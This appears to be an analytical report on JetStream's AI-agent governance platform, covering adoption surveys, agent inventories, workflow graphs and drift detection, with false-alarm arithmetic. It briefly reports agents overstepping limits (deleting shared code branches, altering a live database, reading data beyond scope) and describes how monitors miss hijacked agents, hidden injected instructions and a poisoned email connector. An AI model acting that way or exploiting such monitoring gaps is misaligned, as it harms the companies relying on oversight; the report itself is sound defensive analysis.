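European surveys tend to rank a lack of skills as the top barrier to AI. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, a European Central Bank paper by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, draws on about 6,000 firms surveyed in June and December 2025. Around 70% used AI, but only 7% used it significantly, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026). Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks firms that considered AI why they decided against it. The Bulgarian chamber of commerce (BCCI) sets out the 2025 answers in *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*. For *AI Adoption in Enterprise*, the University of Hong Kong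 asked executives what kept their returns below expectations.

JetStream's best support comes from a survey of 3,500 senior executives by IBM, summarized in AI Magazine's *The Month in Numbers* (2026).

| Survey | Reported by | Most cited obstacle | Privacy, security or legal concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | Palumbo | Unclear returns, 59% | Security compliance among the main reasons, according to JetStream |
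| ECB | Cyprus Mail | Lack of skills | Privacy next, with ethics and compatibility |
| Eurostat | BCCI | Lack of expertise, 70% | Legal uncertainty, 54%; data protection, 53% |
| University of Hong Kong | HKU | Organization and culture, 50% | Risk and compliance, 26% |
| IBM | AI Magazine | Security, 68% | The same 68% |

The percentages can't be compared from row to row because each survey asked different people a different question. The order of the obstacles is more informative, and security comes first only in the survey by a company that sells security. Data security concerns were also common in a 2025 survey by AvePoint, which sells software for managing and protecting data. They affected 68.5% of organizations, and rollouts ran an average of six months late, according to IDM's *Security Concerns Block Enterprise AI Progress*. But inaccurate output troubled 68.7%, so doubt about whether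 AI works was about as common as doubt about whether it is secure.

Survey results also depend on which firms answer. Eurostat's 53% for data protection covers only firms that considered AI and turned it down. Euronews (2026), using Eurostat's data, reports the figure as just under 8% of all EU businesses. Among North Carolina businesses with no plans to use AI in the next six months, about 63% said it did not apply to their work and about 22% cited privacy or security, according to the North Carolina Department of Commerce. Many of these firms would never buy from JetStream, which targets banks, airlines and other large companies. In very large American firms in finance, information and professional services, AI use is 50% to 60%, according to the Census Bureau paper, so lack of trust has not kept AI out of at least half of them. Among American firms of all sizes that use AI, 57% do so in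 three or fewer business functions.

There is some good evidence that worry holds firms back. Mouabbi and Stumpner, in *An AI Adoption Gap Among French Firms?*, found that French firms use AI less than firms in other euro area countries, and that neither their size nor their industries explain the difference. French firms cite skills less often than their peers do, and cite data, privacy and ethical concerns more often. Eurostat's figure for data protection also rose by nearly four points between 2024 and 2025, while its figure for expertise barely changed. Gallup data reported by Jones (2026), in *Why your employees aren’t using AI*, show that nearly half of American workers who do not use AI have ethical objections or concerns about privacy and security. JetStream can do nothing about the ethical objections, which are quite different from concerns about privacy and security.

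In a survey of public sector workers reported in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), more than 70% of both AI users and non-users had concerns about security and privacy. The two groups differed much more in optimism, with 75% of users hopeful about AI in their field, compared with fewer than 40% of non-users. This suggests that fear about security isn't the main thing keeping people from using AI, since non-users would then be clearly more worried than users. However, using AI may have made people hopeful rather than the other way round, and the survey covered government workers rather than company employees.

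Slow adoption may not be due to lack of trust. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of companies on the business version of ChatGPT, describes firms as still learning where AI belongs in their work, which takes time even if they trust it. The 152 chief executives surveyed for BCG's *CEOs Are Starting to See Value from AI. Now Comes Execution* reported barriers that included redesigning people's work, tracking value and funding the change.

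Getting AI into production may also no longer be the hardest part. The software company Domino Data Lab surveyed 639 senior AI leaders in 2026, and 93% said their ability to put AI into production had improved, up from 88% in 2025. But returns were not growing faster than investment for 57% of enterprises, the same share as the year before, according to Carrier Management (2026). JetStream wrote in its blog post that "the ROI is real". In the consulting firm Bain's *Executive Survey*, executives said 80% of their generative AI uses met or beat expectations, but only 23% could tie their projects to new revenue or lower costs.

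In the blog post, JetStream's founders say they have seen security chiefs who cancelled pilots because they could not answer the board's questions about risk, and engineers who were forced to shut down agents they knew worked. This surely happens, especially in regulated industries, but the founders name no companies and give no figures. The surveys suggest that security fears are a common reason for delay, but usually not the main one.

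### Whether visibility and control would remove the fear

Companies with better governance seem to get more from AI. Gartner's *Regular AI System Assessments Triple the Likelihood of High GenAI Value* (2025) found that organizations that regularly audit their AI systems are over three times as likely to get high value from generative AI. Gartner surveyed 360 respondents at organizations with at least 250 employees. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness* reports a similar link in a study with Google Cloud, which sells AI services. But well-run companies tend to do many things well, and a company that already earns a lot from AI has more reason to audit it. Neither study tests what happens when a hesitant company installs software like JetStream's.

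Badly designed controls can make matters worse. In Gartner's *Applying Uniform Governance Across AI Agents* (2026), the analyst Shiva Varma warns against applying the same rules to every agent. Powerful agents can do damage if the rules are too loose, but overly strict rules for simple agents slow down work and drive employees to build their own in secret, which leaves the company knowing less about its AI. Varma adds that human approval can become a formality when reviewers are tired or short of time, giving "a false sense of safety". A business could follow this advice with JetStream's software, which lets it set different limits for different agents, but someone there would still have to choose the limits well.

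In the same release, Gartner's analysts predict that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will "demote or decommission" autonomous AI agents because of "governance gaps identified only after production incidents occur". The release does not explain how they arrived at 40%. JetStream repeated the prediction almost exactly in its July press release, but left out Gartner's point that uniform governance causes such failures. To "demote" an agent presumably means giving it less freedom, for example by making it ask before it acts, and a company that does so after a minor incident may be governing its agents well.

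The forecast describes companies that put agents into production and only afterwards found the gaps in their governance. If it comes true, it will support JetStream's argument that companies are unaware of these gaps and harmed by them. It will also weaken the argument that lack of trust holds back AI, because these companies were not too afraid to deploy.

Companies may pay for visibility and control even if lack of trust isn't holding back their use of AI. In a May 2026 follow-up to its breach study, IBM reported that 85% of organizations planned to spend more on security after learning what the most advanced AI models can do in cyberattacks. In the original study, only 64% planned to spend more after a breach of their own. Three-quarters of organizations in the follow-up said such threats were making them rethink how they deploy agents in their security operations. The 85% figure measures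 plans rather than purchases, and the money could go to security products other than JetStream's. But a company that already runs agents and doesn't know what they are doing has a reason to buy a product that monitors and controls them.

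## How the platform maps what AI agents do

JetStream's software first compiles the Manifest, an inventory of a company's AI, and then draws Blueprints, which show how the items connect. JetStream describes this order in its white paper as "inventory first, governance map second".

### The Manifest

The Manifest lists agents, models, datasets, MCP servers, identities, applications with AI features, and copies of JetStream's own browser extension. It records who owns each item.

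No single system holds all this, so JetStream collects it from several. Model providers such as OpenAI can report which API key was used to call which model. Identity systems such as Okta and Microsoft Entra ID list accounts, and cloud providers log the programs running on their machines. MCP servers can supply records of tool calls. The browser extension covers employees' use of chatbots on web pages, which may leave no other record inside the company.

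Laptops are harder to map. Many companies already run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches devices for signs of attack. Keith Weisman, who heads JetStream's forward-deployed engineering team, writes in *The AI Inventory Problem Your Security Stack Wasn’t Built to Solve* that EDR can search for an AI application by name or by a file's digital fingerprint, but generally can't read the settings file that lists a laptop's MCP servers. JetStream instead sends the laptop a small program that looks for AI tools, reports back and deletes itself. Weisman prefers this to a permanent program, which uses computing power all the time and is always there for attackers to target.

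A scan shows only what is present when it runs, so it may miss an agent that an employee installs after one scan and removes before the next. According to Weisman in *You Can’t Govern the AI You Can’t See*, an inventory that is current in April is probably out of date by June. JetStream therefore relies on its other sources to cover the time between scans.

Weisman reports that JetStream's assessments commonly find coding agents nobody approved, a chat assistant nobody logged, and unencrypted credentials for AI services on employees' devices, but he gives no counts. He acknowledges that the case for an AI inventory is partly practical. The US standards agency NIST asks for one in its voluntary AI guidelines, but the EU's AI Act doesn't require a company to list all its AI.

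A business can get part of the list from tools it may already own. *AI Usage Discovery Process with Cloudflare ZTNA and CrowdStrike Exposure Management* (2026), a guide from the State University of New York, explains how to find which AI services people use, who uses them and how much data they upload. Monitoring what people type into those services, or securing agents, requires paid extras. Listing AI services is therefore the easier part of the job, and JetStream has more to prove with the Blueprint.

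### From log lines to a graph

JetStream builds a Blueprint in four steps: it correlates runs, resolves relationships, constructs a graph and establishes a baseline. It describes each step in one sentence in its white paper and doesn't explain how the software matches one record with another.

Take the telephone company's agent that sends customers copies of their bills. JetStream Security's *JetStream Announces Clearance, an AI Zero Trust Reasoning Engine* (2026) describes a similar agent, which queries a customer record, prepares an attachment and sends an email. Suppose that this support agent uses one model, Model A, and reads customer records through one MCP server. Its owner is Maria Lopez, the head of billing support. One morning, four systems make these invented records, simplified to leave out repeated calls to the model:

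| Time | System | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Model provider | Key ending 4C2 calls Model A |
| 09:14:03 | Customer-records MCP server | Account support-07 reads customer 48213 and receives bill B-7719 |
| 09:14:04 | Customer-records MCP server | Account support-07 reads customer 50377 and receives bill B-8102 |
| 09:14:06 | Document service | Account support-07 creates the attachment B-7719.pdf |
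| 09:14:08 | Email service | Account support-07 sends B-7719.pdf to customer 48213 |

The mapping software has to decide which lines belong to the same job, or run. The order of events is not enough, because the line at 09:14:04 falls in the middle of the sequence but concerns another customer. This is easy when the agent software stamps every event in a run with the same number, as some does. Otherwise, the mapping software has to look for other connections.

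*AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this, using a research system that adds a link when a later tool call explicitly refers to something an earlier call produced, such as a file name. The system links an item *e*, produced by call *j*, to a call *i* if K(*e*) ∩ refs(*i*) ≠ ∅ and *j* < *i*, where K(*e*) is the set of names that identify the item and refs(*i*) is the set of things that call *i* mentions. Under this rule, "B-7719" links the first customer lookup, the attachment and the email, and leaves out customer 50377.

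The call to Model A contains no mention of a bill, so it could belong to either customer's run. In such cases, Wu and colleagues' system uses weaker clues, such as shared search terms, and keeps the resulting guesses separate from the exact matches. The researchers have marked the correct links by hand in only ten agent runs, with 234 links, and call their results preliminary, so the system's general accuracy is still unknown. JetStream doesn't say in its white paper whether a Blueprint distinguishes exact links from guesses.

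**Resolve relationships.** The software next has to work out that the key ending 4C2 and the account support-07 both belong to the support agent, and that Lopez is responsible for it. Rusty Perry, a member of JetStream's advisory board, considers tracing an action to a person the hardest part in practice. By default, the log shows the machine's account and not the person who initiated the action (Perry, 2026, *Nobody Audits Your AI Policy. They Audit the Evidence*).

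The owner may also be someone other than the person who started the run. Lopez is responsible for the support agent, but a customer's email triggered it that morning. The company decides who owns an agent, so ownership can't be determined from logs. JetStream's software can require every Blueprint to have an owner, but if Lopez changes jobs and nobody updates the record, the map will show the wrong person.

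**Construct the graph.** In JetStream's graphs, the nodes, or points, are assets and identities. The edges, or lines between them, are "flows and decisions", and time-stamped evidence supports them. The five log lines could produce these edges:

| From | Relationship | To | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Lopez | owns | Support agent | Ownership entry in the Manifest |
| Support agent | acts as | Account support-07 | Identity system's entry for the account |
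| Support agent | calls | Model A | Model provider, 09:14:02 |
| Support agent | reads, through the MCP server | Customer records | MCP server, 09:14:03 and 09:14:04 |
| Support agent | prepares attachments with | Document service | Document service, 09:14:06 |
| Support agent | sends email with | Email service | Email service, 09:14:08 |

After the agent has handled ten thousand bills, the graph could look the same, but most of its edges would each have ten thousand records behind them. If the agent read the payroll database even once, the graph would gain a new edge. Wu and colleagues' system merges runs in much the same way and counts how many runs support each edge, so rare behaviour stands out.

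Researchers have also built more detailed graphs. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends a general web standard for recording where data came from, and includes individual prompts and responses as nodes. That could help Lopez trace a wrong bill to the exchange that produced it. If the graph's only nodes were assets and identities, she would have to look for that exchange in the evidence supporting each edge.

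The "decisions" in JetStream's description are harder to record than the flows. Suppose the customer's record contains a note asking for copies to go to an accountant, and the agent sends a second email. The log shows that the agent read the note and then sent the email, but not that the note was the cause. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, points out that establishing a cause takes more than reading a log. One method is to run the agent again without the note and see whether it still sends the second email. The agent's own account of its reasons may be wrong. So a Blueprint can be good evidence of what data an agent used but weak evidence of why it acted. JetStream nevertheless promises on its product page that customers will know "who authorized what, when, and why".

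A time stamp also doesn't show whether someone has since altered the record. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper protection among the systems they surveyed. This could matter in a dispute, because the company whose agent did the damage may also hold the logs.

Someone at the telephone company reviews the graph and approves it as the baseline, and the software compares the support agent's later activity with it. If the team replaces Model A and someone accepts the change, JetStream saves a new version of the Blueprint and keeps the history.

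### How a Blueprint differs from similar records

A log contains the same events as the graph, but the reader has to connect them. If someone discovers a flaw in the telephone company's customer-records server, the security team needs to know which agents call it. With a graph, the team can start at the server and follow the edges back to those agents. Perry, in *A Policy Is Not a Control*, uses the term "inherited risk" for the weakness that any agent takes on by using a faulty tool.

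The team may also want to know what an agent could do with a permission it doesn't have yet. Records of past activity can't show this, because the agent has never used the permission. JetStream's chief technology officer, AJ Anand, said at the HumanX conference that Blueprints show which resources a proposed change would let the agent reach, both directly and through other connections. To do this, the software has to combine the record of the agent's activity with data on what its accounts are allowed to do.

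An architecture diagram shows how engineers intended a system to work, and it goes out of date when they change the system without redrawing it. JetStream's main argument for Blueprints is that they follow real activity. But a diagram can show a system that doesn't exist yet, and differences between the plan and the real activity can be useful.

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a piece of software. Perry compares a Blueprint to a bill of materials "for a system that rewires itself", with an added process for approving changes. Newer bill-of-materials tools that cover AI are closer to a Blueprint. According to its PyPI page, *agent-bom* scans a project's files to trace the chain from an agent to its MCP servers, their tools and the credentials involved, and shows what each link can reach. For the support agent, such a scan could list the delete tool on the customer-records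 server even if the agent had never used it, whereas a graph drawn only from activity would leave that tool out.

JetStream's Blueprints are easy to confuse with Microsoft's "agent identity blueprints" because JetStream's software connects to Entra, Microsoft's system for managing logins. A Microsoft blueprint is a template for creating agents' accounts. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026), one template can have up to 250 agent identities in each organization's Entra directory, and it holds the credentials that log them all in. An attacker who can add a credential to the template can therefore act as any of those agents. At the telephone company, a Microsoft blueprint might create the account support-07, and a JetStream Blueprint would show what the agent did with it.

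### When a description becomes a rule

JetStream describes a Blueprint in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In its white paper, the company calls it a map that is based on observed behaviour and updates as the business changes. The company also calls a Blueprint an "operational contract" for the workflow, which suggests a rule. A map should change whenever the agent's behaviour changes, but a rule that did so would be useless because the agent could never break it.

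A Blueprint "requires the description to exist before the workflow goes live", according to *The Agent Is Already Running. Now What?*, JetStream Security's June 2026 account of Anand's talk. This sharpens the conflict, because an agent has no live behaviour to observe before it goes live.

JetStream most likely uses the name "Blueprint" for two graphs. One is the approved version, which stays fixed until someone accepts a change, and the other shows what the agent is doing now. JetStream wrote in its launch blog post that Blueprints "update through authorization workflows", which fits the approved version. For a new agent, a team could write that version in advance or base it on tests. For an agent already running, it would probably start as a record of what the agent already does.

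Other companies have chosen one order or the other. ARMO, which also sells security software, describes an "observe-to-enforce" process in which an agent's observed profile becomes the basis for rules once it stabilizes. The chip company NVIDIA recommends the opposite in *Agent Blueprint Patterns*. Its blueprints are templates in which a team declares the agent's tools, data and permission to make changes before the agent starts work.

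Starting from observation causes trouble when the agent is already misbehaving. JetStream's launch post describes an agent that has been reading customer data outside its intended scope, unnoticed, for weeks. Suppose this is the support agent. It needs the customer's name, email address and latest bill to send a bill, but since its first day it has also been reading each customer's full payment history.

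The telephone company installs JetStream in the sixth week, and the software accurately records what the agent does. If Lopez approves the graph without noticing that the agent should not be reading payment histories, that behaviour becomes part of the approved baseline. Further reads then match the baseline, so they shouldn't trigger an alert.

The map could still help before Lopez approves it, because it may be anyone's first chance to spot the problem. She is more likely to spot it if the map is detailed. A link labelled "reads customer records" covers both the access the agent needs and the access it doesn't, while a list of the fields it reads would make the payment history much easier to notice.

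Anand said that Blueprints use evidence from live activity to find agents with more access than they need. If an agent's account can delete records but never does, the company could consider removing that permission. But checking for unused permissions would not flag the support agent's access to payment histories, because the agent reads them every day and so appears to need them.

To judge the graph, Lopez needs a statement of the agent's purpose that isn't based on observing the agent. Perry recommends attaching a risk assessment and a record of the approved purpose and data flow to the approved design. If the company's privacy team had written "name, email address and latest bill" before looking at the graph, the payment history would stand out. This is good advice, but it requires the kind of paperwork that Blueprints are supposed to reduce, and JetStream writes in the white paper that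 "people hate to document".

The baseline also depends on how long the platform observes an agent. *AgentLoupe* (2026), a paper on monitoring agents, notes that an agent takes different actions each time it receives the same request. A baseline drawn after one day might leave out legitimate but rare work, such as correcting a bill at the end of the year. One drawn after three months would include more of that work, but also more of the agent's mistakes. JetStream doesn't recommend a period in its white paper.

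### What the map can miss

On its product page, JetStream says that Blueprints map "every agentic workflow". The company's own technical posts suggest that this is too strong.

Someone on Lopez's team could paste a customer's bill into a personal chatbot account on her own phone, over a mobile connection. JetStream has no scanner on the phone and no extension in its browser, and the company's identity system has no record of the account because the company didn't issue it.

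Weisman argues that JetStream's gateway, the checkpoint for calls to models and tools, can cover contractors' computers and personal devices, but it covers only those whose AI traffic passes through it. The telephone company can require a contractor who needs its customer database or its keys to a model to route AI traffic through the gateway, but it has no similar leverage over an employee's private account on her own phone.

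The gateway also can't monitor some agents inside the business. JetStream acknowledges in *An AI Gateway Is Insufficient Security Without a Control Plane* that many agents run on cloud and business software platforms whose traffic customers can't send through the gateway. For those agents, JetStream has to rely on what the platforms report. If a platform reports that an agent ran but not which customer records it read, the software has no direct evidence for the edge between the agent and those records.

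Even when JetStream's software has identified an agent, it may not receive a record of everything the agent does. Suppose the support agent writes a small program to prepare its attachments, and that program opens other customers' files. The agent's own log might show only the finished attachment. *AgentSight* (2025) describes this as a gap between two kinds of monitoring. Tools that track an agent's model and tool calls miss what it does through other programs, while tools that monitor the operating system can detect those actions but lack the context to distinguish a harmless task from a malicious one.

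Researchers have made progress on closing this gap. In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that follows an agent's activity from one program to another through the files those programs write and read. In a controlled test, the monitor reconstructed a chain of events missing from the agent's own log. It slowed the computers by at most 3.5% in performance tests. *AgentLoupe* describes a tool that labels an agent's exchanges with its model and carries those labels over to the programs, files and network connections that follow. JetStream may get some similar information from EDR products, which it lists among its sources, but it doesn't explain in the white paper whether a Blueprint connects that information to a particular run.

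A case from September 2025 shows why a record's source matters. JetStream recounts how Koi Security, another security company, found an altered copy of a connector that lets agents send email through the Postmark service. After 15 clean versions, the publisher had added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every message to an attacker. Because the connector added the extra address, the agent's own request would probably have looked normal. The email service's record of what it sent would have been more useful. But if a company had drawn its baseline from that record after the change, the hidden copies could have become part of the approved pattern.

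Such records also leave out most of the human side of the work. *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026) points out that existing standards for tracing AI cover model calls and agents' actions, but not the user's situation or judgement. If one of Lopez's staff has to approve each email, the log can show that he clicked "approve" but not whether he checked that the bill belonged to the right customer.

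For these reasons, a company can't use an inventory to prove that it has found every agent. If the Manifest lists 90 agents, the company knows it has at least 90, but the list doesn't show whether every source missed another one. JetStream's white paper gives no figure for the share of agents its software finds. Published research offers no easy substitute, since Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from an agent's sources to its actions.

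A company could also look for missing agents by starting with the decisions they make. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler argues in *Project Zero for AI Governance* that the core challenge is tracing decisions rather than making an inventory, and that a business should begin by finding out where AI makes them. The telephone company could list all the ways a bill can leave the business and trace each one back to the person or program that sent it. That might turn up an agent the scans had missed, but it would take longer than a scan and cover only the decisions somebody thought to examine.

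The company could also estimate how many agents are missing by comparing two separate lists, a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose JetStream finds 80 agents, a search of purchase records finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists, making 90 different agents in all. JetStream found 40 of the 50 agents in the purchase records, or 80%. If it found the same share of all agents, the total would be about 100, and about ten would be on neither list. The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make an agent more or less likely to be on the other. Free tools on private phones would tend to be missing from both lists, so the true number would probably be higher.

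## How the platform detects departures from the approved map

JetStream's software checks the agents it finds for "drift", the company's name for activity that departs from the approved Blueprint. Drift may be an attack in progress, a mistake, or a sensible change that nobody has approved yet.

Fortune (2026) described the software as flagging an AI system that starts "acting outside its intended purpose". Comparing activity with the baseline cannot guarantee this, because the baseline may itself include improper activity, such as the support agent's reads of payment histories.

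### The six triggers

In its white paper, JetStream Security says the software flags activity that departs from the Blueprint "in meaningful ways", and it gives six examples. Applied to the telephone company's support agent, they might look like this:

| Trigger | What the support agent might do |
|---|---|
| Unapproved dataset | Query the company's financial accounts |
| Tool outside the plan | Call the delete tool on the customer-records server |
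| Unexpected change of identity | Act through an administrator's account instead of support-07 |
| Unapproved model | Use Model B instead of Model A |
| Chain of systems across organizational boundaries | Pass a customer's record to a debt collector's agent |
| Cost above the limit | Spend $900 against a budget of $500 |

The software only has to check whether a dataset, tool or model is on the approved list, and for cost it compares two numbers. The other two triggers require more information about the business. The software needs information about which changes of identity are normal to detect an unexpected one, and a record of which systems belong to which organization to detect a boundary.

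JetStream doesn't define "meaningful" in the white paper. Its web page for security leaders also promises to reveal "behavioral deviations", which could cover anything from the use of a new tool to a few hours of unusually high activity. With triggers this vague, the software has to infer more about which changes to flag.

### The alert and the decision

An alert shows the step that changed, the identity behind it and the assets involved. If the support agent queried the financial accounts, the alert would list the query, the account support-07 and the dataset. The team can then approve the change, which creates a new version of the Blueprint, or block it. JetStream Security's product page, *Security-First AI Governance*, describes blocking as stopping the run. An alert can't undo a query that has already run, so the gateway has to prevent the first unapproved query.

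These details show a reviewer what changed but not whether the change was justified. Lopez would know if her team had just started handling refunds and now needed the accounts, but a security analyst might not. In the white paper's examples, the owner receives the alert about an exceeded budget, but the security team reviews the one about unexpected data access, so the analyst may have to ask Lopez.

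A drift monitor from the networking company Cisco reports changes, such as an altered settings file or a new internet address in the code, then stores the new state as its baseline without requiring approval, even if nobody reads the report. JetStream's approach is safer here because a person has to accept the change, although the white paper doesn't explain what happens to an alert that nobody answers.

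Approving changes one at a time can hide their combined risk. In his HumanX talk, as JetStream Security recounts it, Anand described an agent that gains one extra permission, then one new tool, then one new data source. Each addition looks minor, but together they give an attacker an opening that nobody planned for. If Lopez approves them in three separate weeks, all three become part of the baseline and the software no longer flags them. She could catch this by occasionally comparing the current Blueprint with the first version.

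### Drift, errors and attacks

Errors, where an agent fails at its task, and attacks, where someone deliberately tries to misdirect it, can both happen without drift. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps a log of misbehaviour by agents. In one case, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code store. In another, an agent tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes both to overeagerness, not to an attacker. A drift detector could have flagged the attempted database change if the approved design covered only a test database. It would probably have missed the branch deletion if the agent already had permission to delete branches.

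Some attacks also leave the map unchanged. One of Anand's examples is a compromised MCP server that returns false data, which the agent then acts on. If the customer-records server supplied an attacker's email address instead of the customer's, the support agent would send the bill through the usual email service, and every connection would match the Blueprint.

Three events at the telephone company show what drift detection is good for.

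In JetStream's own example, an agent queries a financial dataset that isn't in the Blueprint. The example suits the product well because the software can flag the query as a departure from the Blueprint without knowing whether the cause was an attack, a badly written instruction or a new duty.

**The provider updates Model A.** If the provider's records show a new version, the software can flag an unapproved model. If the provider changes the model but keeps its name, the records may look the same and the software may miss the change. The update may well be harmless, but it would be unwise to approve it without testing it. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying and testing company agents, treats a forced model change as a new release that needs fresh checks, because it can alter behaviour even when the code stays the same. The alert shows Lopez only that the model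 has changed, so she would still have to test whether the agent attaches the right bills.

**The agent sends the wrong customer's bill.** It reads both customers' records as usual, then emails bill B-8102, which belongs to customer 50377, to customer 48213. It uses the approved model, server, account and email service. This is a privacy breach, but none of the six triggers applies.

Software that reads the content of tool calls has a better, though still not very good, chance of noticing such a mistake. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, turned agents' sessions into graphs and trained detectors to tell attacked sessions from normal ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a detector that used only outward features, such as the tool's name and response length, scored 0.64. One that read the requests and responses scored 0.917,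 but in one test it caught only 37% of the 57 attacks that altered just the agent's requests. Swapping a single value, such as one file's location for another's, can look like normal variation, Zavrak explains, and a wrong customer number is the same kind of change.

### How rare problems produce false alarms

A detector can catch most problems even when nearly all of its alerts are false. Suppose the telephone company's agents complete 200,000 runs a day, of which 20 are improper, and a detector catches 90% of the improper runs and wrongly flags 1% of the proper ones. It raises 18 true alerts and about 2,000 false ones, so only about 0.9% of its alerts are true.

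In general, if *p* is the share of runs that are improper, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of proper runs that it wrongly flags, then:

share of alerts that are true = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is only 0.0001, so *f* matters far more than *d*. Catching all 20 improper runs would add two true alerts and barely change the result. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 200 false alerts, and about 8% of all alerts would be true. For half of the alerts to be true, the detector could flag only about one in 11,000 proper runs.

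The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common improper runs are. If 2,000 of the 200,000 runs were improper, nearly half of the original detector's alarms would be correct, even though the detector itself would be no better. Test results can therefore mislead, because researchers usually include many bad runs so that they have enough to measure. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations, in which attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples.

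At three minutes each, 2,018 alerts would take about 100 hours to review, or a full working day for 13 people. At the lower false-alarm rate, review would take about 11 hours. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends setting a detector's sensitivity by the number of alerts the staff can handle. This is practical, but a small team will have to let more improper runs through.

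Reviewers also get worse with repetition. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of the permission requests they see. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which the testers blocked only 13.6% of the time. They blocked it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

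Anthropic published these results to support an automated alternative to its own permission requests. The testers were writing code in a test environment, and trained analysts reviewing security alerts would probably do better. But if the analysts did no better than the testers, they would act on only two or three of the telephone company's 18 true alerts.

The same data are somewhat encouraging for JetStream. Users rejected 39% of the coding agent's plans, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. People seem to examine a plan more carefully than a stream of small requests. Deciding whether billing support should have access to the financial accounts, as Lopez would after a drift alert, is closer to reviewing a plan, provided she doesn't get hundreds of these alerts.

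A second check can remove some false alarms before anyone sees them. *LumiMAS* (2025), a system for monitoring groups of agents, passes each flagged record to an AI agent that reclassifies it. This cut the false-alarm rate by about 60% on average, but the system also missed slightly more problems. At the telephone company, the same reduction would leave about 800 false alerts a day, and still only about 2% of alerts would be true.

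### What detectors achieve in tests

The invented rates of 90% and 1% are close to the best results in *Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested a detector that turns each run into a graph of steps and dependencies, much as a Blueprint does. The detector learned from 4,494 normal runs and no abnormal ones, then flagged any run that differed too much from them. In a test on 562 other normal runs and 808 abnormal ones, which included attacks and ordinary failures, it caught 89.4% of the abnormal runs and flagged 0.89% of the normal ones.

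The detector's catch rate fell by about a third when the researchers represented normal work as a single pattern instead of 150 separate ones. This somewhat supports JetStream's choice to give each workflow its own Blueprint, since one baseline for a whole company would probably be too crude.

The test was easier than real use in one respect. Abbasi and colleagues point out that Skynet's normal and abnormal runs came from different sources, so the detector may partly have learned to tell the sources apart. The detector was weakest on abnormal runs that closely resembled normal ones, such as when an agent followed instructions hidden in something it read.

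Abbasi and colleagues tested several simpler detectors on synthetic runs in which an attacker had hijacked the agent. One caught 77% of the hijacked runs but wrongly flagged 19% of the rest. If 2% of runs were hijacked, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. A detector that used the order of tool calls did better, catching fewer hijacked runs (68%) but wrongly flagging only 4.5% of the rest. When the researchers hid the names of all the tools it had been trained on, its false-alarm rate rose to 74%. Training it with some names hidden kept the rate between 5% and 7%. A company that keeps adding MCP servers should ask how well a detector works with tools that were not in its training data.

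The best evidence from daily use comes from Uber, where the system described in *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) handles more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. A cheap AI model screens each session and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one, which can inspect a tool's source code and look up company policy. On the team's own benchmark, the system caught 28 of 42 malicious tasks and flagged none of 260 harmless ones. That is a good result, but 260 tasks are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%.

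At Uber, human reviewers judged 49% of the alerts they saw to be false and 34% to be true. The other 17% correctly flagged suspicious activity that wasn't malicious, mostly by Uber's own security testers. The share of true alerts was much higher than the 0.9% in the telephone company example. One likely reason is that many of the true alerts came from a common problem, employees' agents exposing passwords and other credentials. The researchers also tuned the system to avoid false alarms even if it missed some attacks, and nobody knows how many it missed in daily use.

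The last column of this table applies each detector's test rates to the telephone company's 20 improper runs in 200,000:

| Study | Bad runs caught | Proper runs flagged | Share of alerts that would be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 89.4% | 0.89% | 1.0% |
| Abbasi and colleagues, order of tool calls | 68.2% | 4.5% | 0.15% |
| Zavrak, content of tool calls | 76.9% | 10.7% | 0.07% |
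| Li and colleagues, benchmark | 66.7% | 0 of 260 | Too few tasks to estimate |

JetStream calls its drift alerts "precise", but it gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate in the white paper where it makes that claim, on its product page or in its account of Anand's talk.

### The case for exact rules

JetStream has a good answer to the false-alarm problem, which is to check agents' actions against explicit rules. The detectors in these studies mostly estimate whether a run looks suspicious, and any estimate is sometimes wrong. Enforcing a rule such as "the support agent may not use the financial accounts" only requires checking whether the agent queried those accounts, so if the baseline is right, every alert is a real violation.

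*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, makes a similar case. It describes an AI agent and an ordinary program that run the same script and connect to the internet in the same way. A detector that looks only at behaviour must flag both or neither, but one that also checks which outside service each contacts can flag only the agent. The paper argues that what matters is whether the company has authorized an agent, which can't be determined from the agent's behaviour.

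Uber's experience also supports exact rules, at least for simple problems. Li and colleagues added a check that uses fixed patterns and a measure of randomness to search employees' prompts for text that looks like a password or key. Of the 212 strings it flagged as credentials, 206 were real. They found that such checks work for known patterns but fail when detection requires understanding what a tool does or why an agent used it.

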